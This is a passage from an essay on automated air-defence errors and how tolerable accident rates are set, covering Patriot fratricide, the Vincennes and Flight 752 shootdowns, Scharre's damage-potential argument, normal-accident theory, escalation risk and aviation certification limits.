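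Hawley (2007) reports in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that operational tests had already shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but its developers never fully corrected this, and the warnings did not reach the people who wrote the training. Crews practised set drills until they could perform them quickly, and the Army often put inexperienced people in the key positions. The Army's board of inquiry thought Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. When crews followed the computer without question, they showed the automation bias that experimenters had found in students and pilots, but their commanders had also encouraged them to do so.

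Hawley had warned the Army about these dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he may have been inclined to see the shootdowns as proof that he was right. But the Army's board and the Defense Science Board also criticised how much the crews relied on the software.

He puts the rate of fratricide at 18%, because two of the 11 engagements by American Patriot units were of friendly aircraft. This is a share of engagements, so it is a poor measure of the danger to an individual flight. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights, and Patriot shot down roughly one for every 20,000. The other nine engagements were all of ballistic missiles, so the Tornado, which was misidentified, was the only target that American Patriot crews engaged as an anti-radiation missile during the campaign.

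### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

When friends greatly outnumber enemies, a large share of a system's alarms can be false even if its error rate is low. The Defense Science Board counted nine ballistic missile engagements in 30 days, fewer than one for every 4,000 friendly flights.

Suppose Patriot recognises 95% of ballistic missiles and misreads one friendly flight in 10,000 as a missile. These rates are invented, and treating each flight as one chance of a mistake is a simplification.

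- True alarms: 9 × 0.95 = about 8.6
- False alarms: 41,000 ÷ 10,000 = 4.1
- Share of alarms that are friendly aircraft: 4.1 ÷ (8.6 + 4.1) = about 32%

The computer correctly identifies 99.99% of friendly flights, yet friendly aircraft trigger roughly a third of its missile alarms. An operator who knows only that the computer is almost never wrong will trust those alarms far too much.

The next table compares this setting with a looser and a stricter one, using the same numbers of flights and missiles. Its error rates are also invented.

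| Setting | Missiles recognised | Friendly flights misread | True alarms | False alarms | Missiles missed | Share of alarms that are friendly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 99% | 1 in 2,000 | 8.9 | 20.5 | 0.1 | 70% |
| Middle | 95% | 1 in 10,000 | 8.6 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 32% |
| Strict | 80% | 1 in 100,000 | 7.2 | 0.4 | 1.8 | 5% |

Moving from the middle setting to the strict one removes nearly four false alarms but lets through one or two more missiles. In 2003 commanders feared that Iraqi missiles might carry chemical weapons, so they could not easily dismiss those extra misses.

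The number of attackers matters as much as the setting. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles during the same 41,000 flights, the middle setting would have produced 855 true alarms and the same 4.1 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 200 would have been for a friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore sensibly use automatic mode during a mass attack and switch it off a week later, even with the same software.

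This calculation simplifies the real situation. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with so many batteries and flights, Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, and each observation was another opportunity for a mistake. These opportunities were not independent, because a jet with a broken transponder doesn't answer any query. The calculation also fits the F/A-18 shootdown poorly, because the false track came from interference, not from misreading the aircraft's flight.

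### What changed after 2003

The US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the first change. After the second shootdown, it barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless it specifically approved the engagement. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before approval can be given. In effect, the Air Force had nearly eliminated the risk of false engagements by accepting that missiles might get through. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was defending, so the decision harmed no one.

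The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, creating safe return corridors, improving the exchange of information between air defence systems and giving operators more control. Hawley quotes it as also advising that crews should train on confusing scenarios that include surprises. The American military has since replaced Mode 4 with Mode 5.

The Army also replaced the standby procedure. Hawley's *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) describes a new control called Weapon Safe, which prevents the battery from firing until an operator consents to the engagement. This is a clear improvement because consent now applies to a particular track, but it gives the operator no new evidence about what that track is.

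Training improved less. Trainees now practise situations like those of 2003 and learn to question the computer's classification, but by 2017 Hawley had seen no substantial increase in the length of training. Crews also changed jobs before they became really proficient. In later tests of new Patriot software, crews still made similar errors, particularly when events departed from the script. Hawley argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, even if the rules require a person at the controls.

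Hawley nevertheless supports highly automated air defence in some circumstances. If dozens of ballistic missiles arrive together, people checking each one will be too slow.

### When people choose the target

In some of the worst false engagements, people decided to fire. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus A300 flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis combat system and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain authorised the launch about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

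According to the Navy's investigation (1988), Aegis correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members reported a military code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and told the captain the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The investigators thought an operator had left the IFF equipment aimed at Bandar Abbas, which was also a military airfield, and had picked up another aircraft's reply. They attributed the reports of a descent to stress and the crew's expectation of an attack.

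An automatic rule against firing at a climbing aircraft with a civilian code would have saved the airliner. But the ship's equipment also contributed to the mistake. Its large displays did not show altitude, so the crew had to compare successive numbers on smaller screens to tell whether the aircraft was climbing or descending.

The captain also had a recent example of the opposite error. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft had hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles in the same gulf, killing 37 sailors. The crew had not fired at the aircraft or the missiles, and the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby. Afterwards, the Navy stressed that captains did not have to wait for an attack before defending their ships.

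On 8 January 2020, a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 shortly after take-off from Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran had fired missiles at American forces in Iraq a few hours earlier and expected a response, but had left its airspace open to airliners. According to Iran's final report (2021), the unit had recently moved its launcher and failed to realign it, so the system showed directions wrong by 107 degrees and the airliner seemed to be approaching from a different direction. The operator tried to report the target, but the message did not reach the command centre, and he fired without the required permission. This account comes from the government responsible for the shootdown. A Canadian review (2021) found no evidence that the attack was premeditated, but criticised Iran for failing to support much of its explanation.

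The *Vincennes* and Flight 752 shootdowns killed 466 people, and the Patriot shootdowns killed three. These numbers depend mainly on whether the target was an airliner or a fighter, and nobody has counted how often people correctly held their fire, so the comparison does not show that people are less reliable than Patriot's computer. The two airliner cases show that a human decision is not enough to protect an airliner if the person has wrong information and expects an attack.

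Militaries still shoot down their own side's aircraft. In December 2024 the cruiser *Gettysburg*, another Aegis ship, shot down a Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members survived. *Five minutes of chaos* (Seck, 2025) reports that the Navy's investigation blamed rushed training and failed equipment. Investigators had made similar criticisms of Patriot two decades earlier.

On 2 March 2026, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during Iranian missile and drone attacks, and all six crew members ejected safely. The US military attributed the losses to Kuwaiti friendly fire. NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* relayed an early Wall Street Journal report that the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18 had mistakenly fired three missiles at them. In June, CBS News' *Pilot of fighter jet downed over Iran was previously shot down* also attributed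 the losses to a Kuwaiti fighter.

A former American fighter pilot quoted by NDTV was perplexed by the incident because a pilot on an air defence mission should begin with an IFF query. Early reports did not establish whether the F-15Es' transponders were on. Even if they were off, he argued, the lack of a reply alone would not have justified an attack. The Congressional Research Service still listed the three aircraft as friendly-fire losses in October, among four F-15Es it counted as destroyed in the war, according to Outlook India's *From Reapers To F-15s*. The list draws on official statements and public reports, so it doesn't independently confirm who fired. Neither government appears to have published a final investigation.

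In a later case, the US Air Force lost an F-16 near Iran on 4 December 2026. Gordon (2026) reported the next day in *Friendly Fire Believed Responsible for Downed F-16 Near Iran* that another American fighter had probably shot it down, but this account was preliminary.

### The drone that no sensor detected

The deadliest attack on American forces in the same war was an Iranian drone strike, not a false engagement. The drone hit a command post at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait on 1 March 2026, killing six soldiers and wounding more than 30. The US Army's investigation, made public in redacted form in December, found that neither radar nor any other defence had detected the drone and that no alarm had sounded, according to The Straits Times' *Army made ‘every effort’ to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026).

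The soldiers had been in bunkers since an alarm at 7 a.m. Loudspeakers announced the all-clear at about 9:38, and the soldiers took off their helmets and went back to work. The drone came through the roof about 20 minutes later. Survivors told investigators that they heard an unfamiliar sound for about ten seconds before the explosion, according to KJLH's *Army investigation indicates air defenses failed in deadly Kuwait attack*, and this was probably their only warning.

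The sensors missed the drone, so there was no track to fire at. A looser firing rule would not have helped, and it would not have mattered whether the nearest battery was in manual or automatic mode. Hindustan Times' *US sensors failed to detect jet-powered Iranian drone that killed 6 servicemen* gives two possible reasons for the failure. The drone had a jet engine, which made it faster than the propeller-driven type that American crews usually met, and it dived almost vertically, so it was hard to tell where it had come from. The public parts of the Army's report do not settle why the sensors missed it.

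The Army concluded that it had made "every effort" to prevent casualties, noting that Iran had launched hundreds of ballistic missiles and thousands of drones and that American and allied forces had intercepted most of them. But one soldier told investigators that he knew of no air defence at the port. The Associated Press had earlier reported that the port's only American air defence was a Patriot system, poorly suited to shooting down drones, near another base. *Iranian drone that killed 6 US troops in Kuwait evaded air defenses* (2026) adds that Pentagon leaders had reportedly rejected repeated recommendations to send Ukrainian interceptor drones to bases in the region.

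The Army's evidence does not really answer the soldiers' complaint, because a high interception rate across the war is compatible with very weak protection at one port. An American official told the Associated Press that the inquiry set out to establish facts, not wrongdoing, according to Arab News' *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses*. So the absence of recommended punishments says little about whether commanders made mistakes. One of the wounded officers has asked Congress for an outside investigation.

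American forces had missed a drone in similar circumstances two years earlier. In January 2024, one killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a small base in Jordan. Officials first suggested that the defenders had mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Drone that killed U.S. troops in Jordan probably went undetected* later reported that, according to an initial military assessment, it had probably flown too low to be detected. Better IFF might have saved the soldiers if the crew had confused the two drones, but detecting a drone they had missed would require more or better-placed sensors. The base also had no weapon that could shoot a drone down, only electronic equipment to disrupt its controls or navigation.

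In Kuwait, the two kinds of error came a day apart. The drone hit Port Shuaiba on 1 March, and the F-15Es went down on 2 March while more Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. NDTV described Kuwaiti forces as on edge after the first attack. People who have just seen the harm done by a missed attacker are likely to demand less evidence before the next shot, though nobody has shown that the missed drone made the Kuwaiti pilot quicker to fire.

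## What keeps an automation accident from growing

Each of the accidents described so far killed at most a few hundred people and then stopped, partly because an aircraft or weapon has limited energy and reach. People can also usually stop a weapon that is firing at the wrong targets, other machines of the same type seldom fail at the same moment, and investigators often have time to repair a fault before it kills again. If any of these limits fails, losses can be much larger.

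### Energy and reach

A crashing airliner can kill the people on board and those it hits on the ground, but it can crash only once. A defensive weapon can fire only its loaded ammunition, at targets within range. A Phalanx gun holds about 1,550 rounds and fires up to 75 a second, so it would run out after about 20 seconds of continuous fire. A Patriot battery has far fewer missiles, but one missile can destroy an airliner tens of kilometres away.

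A weapon's reach also depends on how long it can search. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), compares weapons that attack radars. A pilot fires the HARM missile at a known or likely radar, and it flies for about four and a half minutes. The Harpy, a drone that dives into any enemy radar it finds, can search for more than two and a half hours. If both had the same faulty seeker, the Harpy would be more likely to find a wrong target, though neither could hit more than one. A reusable drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could hit a wrong target with each missile.

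### Time until someone stops it

An autonomous weapon might make fewer mistakes than one that needs a person's approval and still be more dangerous, Scharre argues, because it can do more damage before anyone regains control. He calls this its "damage potential". It depends on how harmful a single mistake is, how fast the weapon engages targets, how long people take to correct it, how much ammunition it has and how far it can reach. Scharre lists these factors without combining them, but a simple formula captures most of his argument:

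loss = false engagements per minute × minutes until stopped × loss per engagement

As an invented example, suppose a battery has 16 interceptors, and a fault makes its computer label two friendly fighters a minute as missiles. Each interceptor hits a fighter and kills its crew of two. If an operator must approve each shot, the battery's operators can stop the firing as soon as they learn of the mistake, here after two minutes. If the battery fires until someone switches it off, they need four minutes to recognise the fault and shut it down.

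| Arrangement | False engagements per minute | Minutes until stopped | Deaths per engagement | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator checks each target and approves one in four | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Operator approves every target without checking | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Battery fires until the crew switch it off | 2 | 4 | 2 | 16 |
| Crew cannot switch it off, and it fires all 16 interceptors | 2 | 8 | 2 | 32 |

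Even an operator who approves everything halves the deaths in this example, because the battery stops firing when the operator stops approving. Scharre compares a person in this role to the circuit breakers that halt trading when share prices fall too fast. The Patriot crews of 2003 did not prevent either shootdown, but they could stop the battery before it shot down more aircraft.

The formula assumes that the fault keeps recurring, which is not always true. Scharre thinks the cause of the F/A-18 shootdown was probably too rare to happen again, but the misclassification and IFF failure that killed the Tornado's crew could have recurred if enough aircraft had flown past. Stopping the weapon quickly also does not save the first victims. If the first false target is an airliner with 290 people on board, they all die even under the safest arrangement in the table. The table also leaves out anyone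 killed by a real missile that arrives while the operator is deciding.

Designers can reduce the rate of false engagements as well as how long they continue. The American C-RAM system, which defends bases against rockets and mortar shells, automatically blocks fire in a sector around each friendly aircraft. An operator then confirms that the target is a rocket or shell and that no friendly aircraft is in the way. The computer tracks aircraft more precisely than a person could, while the operator may recognise a situation that the programmers didn't foresee.

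Stopping a weapon is harder if its operators are far away, because they may lose the radio link. Its designers have to decide in advance what it will do if that happens. They can have it attack only targets that people have already approved, defend itself if attacked, or go on choosing new targets, which Scharre calls "fail-deadly". A crew on the same ship or base as the weapon can stop it without a radio link by cutting its power.

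### One fault in many machines

Every machine that runs the same software has the same faults. People's mistakes vary more, and Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers would make the same mistake. He may overstate the difference, because people who share training and procedures also share errors. Patriot crews in different batteries, for example, had all learned to trust the same computer.

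A shared fault may not make every machine fail at once, because something has to trigger it. In each 737 MAX crash, the trigger was a bad reading from the aircraft's own sensor, and the crashes happened more than four months apart. A trigger that reaches many machines together is more dangerous. Scharre repeats a retired American general's account of eight F-22 fighters whose computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. Testing had not revealed the problem, and the Air Force nearly lost the aircraft. In a war, the enemy can supply the trigger. If it discovers a false signal that fools one battery, it can wait and use that signal against all the batteries on the same night.

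If failures are spread out, the loss depends on how often the fault causes a crash and how quickly people can find and repair it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a software fault destroys one flight in every 200,000 and investigators need 60 days to find and correct it.

- A fleet of 400 aircraft, each making four flights a day, makes 1,600 flights a day. It would have a crash about every 125 days, or about 0.5 more crashes on average during the investigation.
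- A fleet of 4,000 aircraft would have a crash about every 12.5 days, or about five more during the investigation.

Grounding the fleet immediately after the first crash reduces both figures to zero. Grounding is more urgent for a more popular aircraft, even though the risk to each passenger is the same.

But regulators will ground a fleet only if they suspect that its aircraft share a fault. They let the 737 MAX keep flying after its first crash, but acted on the A320 a month after an incident that killed nobody. Grounded aircraft are safe, though grounding them is expensive.

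A commander who switches off every battery of one type may leave a city undefended. American commanders accepted a similar risk after the second Patriot shootdown, and were lucky that no more missiles came. A second type of weapon with different software would provide some protection while engineers repaired the first, but the military would have to maintain both types and train crews for each.

### Are serious accidents inevitable?

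The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies are interactively complex, so separate failures can combine in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called the results "normal accidents", by which he meant inevitable rather than frequent.

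He developed the theory after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In Scharre's account, moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut down two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, so their water could not reach the reactor. A repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. Then a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. All of this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to find the closed valve, and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one. Nobody died, but the clean-up cost about $1 billion.

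Perrow also doubted that adding backups would solve the problem, because they make a system more complicated and can encourage people to take risks. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger. NASA's managers launched it in cold weather partly because they expected a second rubber seal to hold if the first one failed. But the failure of the first seal caused the second to fail too.

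Other researchers answered Perrow by studying "high-reliability organisations", which did dangerous work with few accidents. These included air traffic control and American aircraft carriers. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) found in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* that even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier's flight deck could halt flights immediately, and had a duty to do so if something looked dangerous. Officers might criticise the decision later but did not punish a sailor for being wrong. Almost the entire crew changed about every 40 months, so everyone was constantly teaching or learning, which the researchers thought helped to prevent complacency. When the Navy shortened one ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, the risks to its crew and equipment visibly increased.

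The safety records of such organisations are impressive but hard to interpret. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. The fleets differed in size, however, and the later aircraft were much better. The Navy's submarine record is somewhat stronger evidence. It lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. Scharre cites testimony from 2003 that it had since lost only one, which SUBSAFE had not certified. He doubts that many different armed forces could apply the same discipline to every autonomous weapon.

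Leveson and colleagues criticise both theories. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airliners have very few accidents. He also admitted that he may have judged how tightly coupled an industry was partly by its accident rate, which would make his argument circular. Against the other theory, they argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately made it loosely coupled. Controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers could also delay or divert aircraft, especially in peacetime, when the researchers visited. These organisations therefore don't show that good management can make a tightly coupled system safe.

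Perrow agrees in *Accidents, Normal* that separation rules and narrow routes loosened the coupling in air traffic control. His prediction that accidents are inevitable is almost impossible to disprove, because an accident could always follow a long safe record. His advice to look for tight coupling is more useful, since engineers can often reduce it by adding time or distance between steps.

Loosening the coupling is harder in missile defence, because a battery's crew cannot delay an incoming missile the way a controller can delay an airliner by telling it to circle for ten minutes. The crew can still loosen it at other points, for example by requiring separate approval for each shot or routing friendly aircraft around the battery. UNIDIR doubts that a culture of reliability among operators is enough for autonomous weapons, because the operators may not see what the weapon is doing in time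 to correct it.

### Escalation between states

Ammunition and range limit what a weapon can destroy, but not how a government responds to the loss of its aircraft. That response is the main way a local error can become a much larger disaster. If a mistaken shot started a war between nuclear-armed states, the war could kill far more people than the weapon itself could.

For an error by an automated defensive weapon to start a war, the weapon would have to hit another country's forces or citizens, and that country would have to believe the attack was deliberate or feel unable to let it pass. It would then have to retaliate, and leaders on both sides would have to fail to stop the exchange. If each of the last three steps had a 1 in 10 chance of following the one before, 1 in 1,000 such hits would lead to war. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and a crisis would probably raise all of them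 together.

Past shootdowns are fairly reassuring about the risk of escalation. In September 1983, a Soviet fighter destroyed a Korean airliner and killed 269 people, including a member of the US Congress, but the United States did not retaliate with force. Iran did not start a wider war after the *Vincennes* shot down its airliner in 1988, and about two weeks later it accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution in its war with Iraq. In both cases people had decided to fire, and the governments had days to consider their response.

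Scharre worries about a faster sequence, a "flash war" in which autonomous weapons on both sides react to each other before anyone can intervene. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell by nearly 10% within minutes. An automated program had sold a very large number of shares in 20 minutes instead of over several hours, and high-speed trading programs reacted to the sale. Researchers still dispute the causes, and American prosecutors later accused a London trader of manipulating the market. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which pause trading when prices move too sharply, but there is no regulator with the power to pause a war.

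The comparison doesn't fit purely defensive weapons well. Trading programs respond directly to one another, whereas an interceptor destroys an incoming missile and doesn't strike the country that launched it. Two ships' Phalanx guns could not start a battle with each other from beyond the horizon. A flash war would require weapons that can attack the other side without a person's approval. Scharre's example of an armed autonomous drone patrolling during a crisis is more worrying, because sending it out could let a computer decide whether to start the fighting.

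Nuclear warning systems provide the best evidence that a machine's error could have enormous consequences. In 1979 a training tape left in an American computer made officers think a Soviet attack had begun, until radars showed otherwise. In 1980 a faulty chip produced another false alarm, and the president's national security adviser was about to tell him that 2,200 missiles were on their way. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet system reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more than five and reported a malfunction. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as launches. Scharre acknowledges that nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done if he had reported an attack.

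These incidents show that false alarms can reach people who make decisions about nuclear war, but not that a mistaken shot by a ship or battery would do the same. In each case, people recognised the error in time. No automated defensive weapon is known to have started a war by mistake. The probability that one will is unknown, though it is presumably much higher during a confrontation between nuclear powers than in a conflict like the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

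Moscow and Washington had a hotline during the 1983 false alarm, but as Scharre points out, Soviet leaders had no reason to believe an American denial, and they would have had only minutes to decide whether to launch their own missiles. By contrast, after a single mistaken shot by a defensive weapon, the government fired on can usually wait to see whether the firing stops.

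## How a tolerable accident rate is chosen

Flying airliners and firing missiles always carry some risk of a crash or of hitting a friendly aircraft, so somebody has to decide how many accidents to tolerate. Regulators and researchers have tried four methods: studying the risks people already take, asking people what they would accept, weighing the cost of each improvement against the lives it saves, and requiring new machines to be no more dangerous than the old ones.

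### Inferring tolerance from behaviour

The engineer Chauncey Starr (1969) argued in *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* that a society gradually works out an acceptable balance between a technology's dangers and benefits. If so, existing death rates show what people will tolerate. Starr estimated deaths per hour of exposure for activities such as driving, flying, hunting and using electricity. He measured the benefit in dollars, as what participants spent on a voluntary activity or what an involuntary one added to their income.

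In 1969, Chauncey Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times greater from voluntary activities than from involuntary ones with the same benefit. The risk people accept also seemed to rise with roughly the cube of the benefit, so they would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. He thought people might use the death rate from disease, about one in a million per hour, as a yardstick for other risks.

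The main objection is that people may put up with a risk without approving of it, because they don't know its size or have no alternative. Starr counted about four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and used that figure to judge nuclear plants, but nobody had asked the public whether that number was acceptable. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, re-examined his relationships between benefit and risk and found that the results depended heavily on how the analyst handled the data.

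The distinction between voluntary and involuntary risks is hard to apply to automation. Passengers choose to fly but not which flight control software the aircraft uses, and people living under the approach path choose neither.

### Asking people directly

*How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) tested Starr's conclusions with a questionnaire. The researchers asked 76 people in Oregon, members of a civic organisation and their spouses, about 30 activities and technologies, including commercial aviation, handguns and nuclear power. Some rated the risks and others the benefits. All judged how much safer each activity would have to be to become acceptable, and rated its risk on nine qualities, such as whether people chose it, understood it or dreaded it.

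The participants thought most of the 30 activities were already too dangerous, which contradicts Starr's assumption that society has settled on a balance it accepts. They did tolerate more risk from voluntary activities, but also from familiar ones and those they felt able to control. The nine qualities largely reduced to two factors. One reflected how unfamiliar and poorly understood a risk was, and the other reflected how certain it was to kill and how much people dreaded it. Nuclear power scored near the worst end of almost every scale.

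This may explain why a crash caused by software alarms people more than one caused by a pilot's mistake, even if the same number die. It doesn't show how many crashes a regulator should allow, because the group was small and unrepresentative and there is no obvious way to convert a dread rating into a failure rate. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, doubted that anyone could identify a single "socially acceptable" threshold.

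A regulator who follows public dread too closely can also save fewer lives, because money spent on a dreaded risk that rarely kills anyone is not available for an ordinary one that kills more. The economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi argue in *Risk Within Reason* that society overreacts to unlikely but vivid dangers and does too little about ordinary ones such as driving.

### Weighing cost against reduction

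British safety law instead uses a test called ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". It requires whoever creates a risk to keep reducing it until the next reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. The test comes from a 1949 case about a miner killed when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The judges held that an employer may refuse a precaution only if its cost is in "gross disproportion" to the risk.

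Suppose a modification to a fleet would prevent five deaths over the life of the aircraft, and the regulator values each prevented death at $10 million. Under an ordinary cost-benefit test, the regulator would require the modification if it cost up to $50 million. Under ALARP, if the regulator considers a cost grossly disproportionate once it exceeds three times the benefit, it would require the modification at up to $150 million. These figures are invented, and the law does not fix the multiple.

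ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") usually applies between two limits. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for workers, or 1 in 10,000 for members of the public, was intolerable in nearly all circumstances. If the yearly risk was below about 1 in a million, the regulator would not normally require further action to reduce it.

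Any regulator with a limited budget implicitly puts a price on life, though critics object to doing so. The more serious difficulty is that the answer to how much safety is enough depends on who pays for it. A manufacturer that bears the cost has a reason to exaggerate it, while people who are at risk and pay nothing have little reason to stop asking for more safety. Zeckhauser and Viscusi warn that this second situation tends to lead to excessive spending.

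### Requiring no loss of safety

Under an equivalence test, whoever proposes a new arrangement must show it is at least as safe as the one it replaces. The regulator doesn't have to put a price on life or survey the public. French railways have long used a version of this test for new systems, and EASA has applied it to flying airliners with smaller crews.

American aircraft certification applies this principle to individual features. If a design doesn't meet the letter of a rule, the manufacturer can ask the FAA to find that other features provide an "equivalent level of safety". According to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), a revision of its certification rules, the agency had been using such findings and special conditions for flight control technology that the older rules did not adequately cover.

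The test's weakness is that it depends on how safe present practice is. If present practice is needlessly dangerous, the test preserves the danger. It may also block a change to an extremely safe practice that would save money or lives elsewhere at a tiny added risk. And because the test keeps only the accident rate constant, the number of crashes doubles if the number of flights doubles.

### One failure in a billion hours

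The best-known limit in aviation safety comes largely from an equivalence argument. Since the 1960s, regulators have wanted each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a failure expected to kill several people and usually to destroy the aircraft, to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. They derived the figure in three steps:

- Past records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour.
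- Aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these accidents, or 10⁻⁷ per hour.
- If an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, each can have a hundredth of that, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on rule 25.1309, attributes this reasoning to the British authorities who certified Concorde. They first set the total of 10⁻⁷, then found that adding up every hazard was impractical, so they divided the total equally among an assumed 100 conditions. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. The European guidance, in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, gives the same derivation. It states that serious accidents caused by systems should be no more likely in new designs than in the past, and that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily".

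Less severe failures can happen more often. Both agencies use the scale below.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
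| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

The tolerable rate of a failure depends on its severity category. Boeing rated a false activation of MCAS as "major", so it could tolerate that failure 10,000 times as often as one rated "catastrophic".

The limit is less strict than it sounds. A fleet of 4,000 aircraft that each fly 60,000 hours will fly 240 million hours in total, so a condition exactly at the limit would have about a one in four chance of destroying an aircraft during the fleet's life. If all 100 conditions were at the limit, the fleet would lose about 24 aircraft to system failures. The actual number should be much lower, because most conditions are probably well below the limit. But a modern aircraft with 500 catastrophic conditions could meet the limit for each one and still allow five times the intended total risk.

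The historical accident rate that regulators started from is also out of date. Airbus's rate for the newest generation of jets is 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, or about 0.02 per million hours if an average flight lasts two hours. That is a fiftieth of the regulators' starting rate. "Fatal" and "serious" accidents are not quite the same, but repeating the derivation with today's rate would give a limit of roughly one failure in 50 billion hours. The FAA has kept the Concorde figure because it considers the safety achieved in service acceptable, and it says its numbers are not targets for the accident rate.

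This defence is reasonable, because the number was never the only safeguard. The FAA also tells manufacturers to assume that any single component will fail and to design the aircraft to survive the failure. A manufacturer can't normally satisfy this rule by calculating that a critical part will break only once in ten billion hours.

### The 2024 revision

The FAA's revised rule, in force since September 2024, explicitly requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. It also covers latent failures, which nobody notices when they happen. Suppose a backup valve has a one in ten chance of being stuck on any given flight, and the main valve fails once in 100 million hours. Together they meet the one-in-a-billion limit on average, but on one flight in ten, a failure of the main valve alone would cause a catastrophe.

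The FAA acknowledged that its earlier rules did not prevent it from certifying such a design. Manufacturers must now eliminate significant latent failures where practical, and otherwise minimise the time they can remain hidden. If two failures could together cause a catastrophe and one of them could stay hidden for more than one flight, the manufacturer must also show that adding more fault tolerance would be impractical. For these designs, the combined probability of the hidden failures must not exceed 1 in 1,000, and once one has occurred, the remaining chance of catastrophe must be no more than about 1 in 100,000 per hour. A design at both limits would have a catastrophe once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the overall limit allows, so it must do better on at least one of them.

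EASA had adopted very similar requirements in January 2020. Almost every organisation that commented on the American proposal asked the FAA to match EASA's requirements more closely, because a manufacturer that sells in both markets has to satisfy both agencies.

An hourly average can also hide a period of higher risk within a flight. MathPages, an individual's website, compares two systems on an aircraft that makes ten-hour flights. One has a constant failure rate of one in a billion per hour. The other has 20 times that rate during the first half hour and can't fail afterwards, so both have the same hourly average. If an airline used the second system on one-hour flights, its average failure rate would be ten times the limit.

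### What the aircraft limit leaves out

The calculation covers only failures of aircraft systems, which caused about a tenth of the accidents in the original estimate. Its most important omission is human error. Both agencies define a mistake by a pilot, mechanic or designer as a possible cause of a failure rather than a failure itself, so the calculation gives it no separate probability.

The regulators had a good reason for this choice because, according to EASA, no validated methods exist for reliably predicting how often crews will make errors. EASA therefore asks manufacturers to make errors harder to commit and easier to notice and reverse, for example with guarded switches or a display that lets pilots review a new route before activating it. It also advises manufacturers to test the cockpit with crews in a simulator, and warns that too many protections can encourage pilots to work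 around them.

An aircraft can therefore meet the limit and still be easy to misuse. No component failed on Asiana 214, so the crash would not count toward the 777's allowed failure rate. Human error can also enter the calculation indirectly, through an assumption that the crew will respond correctly. Boeing's low rating for MCAS depended on such an assumption. After the two MAX crashes, Congress directed the FAA to make manufacturers document the pilot response times they assume, and the 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

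The limit also excludes sabotage. Excluding it is tolerable for an airliner, which most people don't want to attack, but would be absurd for a weapon.

### How the US military accepts risk

The American military classifies each hazard and decides how senior an official must be to accept it, rather than setting one limit for all its weapons comparable to the one-in-a-billion limit. The Department of Defense sets out this method in *MIL-STD-882E*, a system safety standard that dates from 2012 and was last revised in 2023, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

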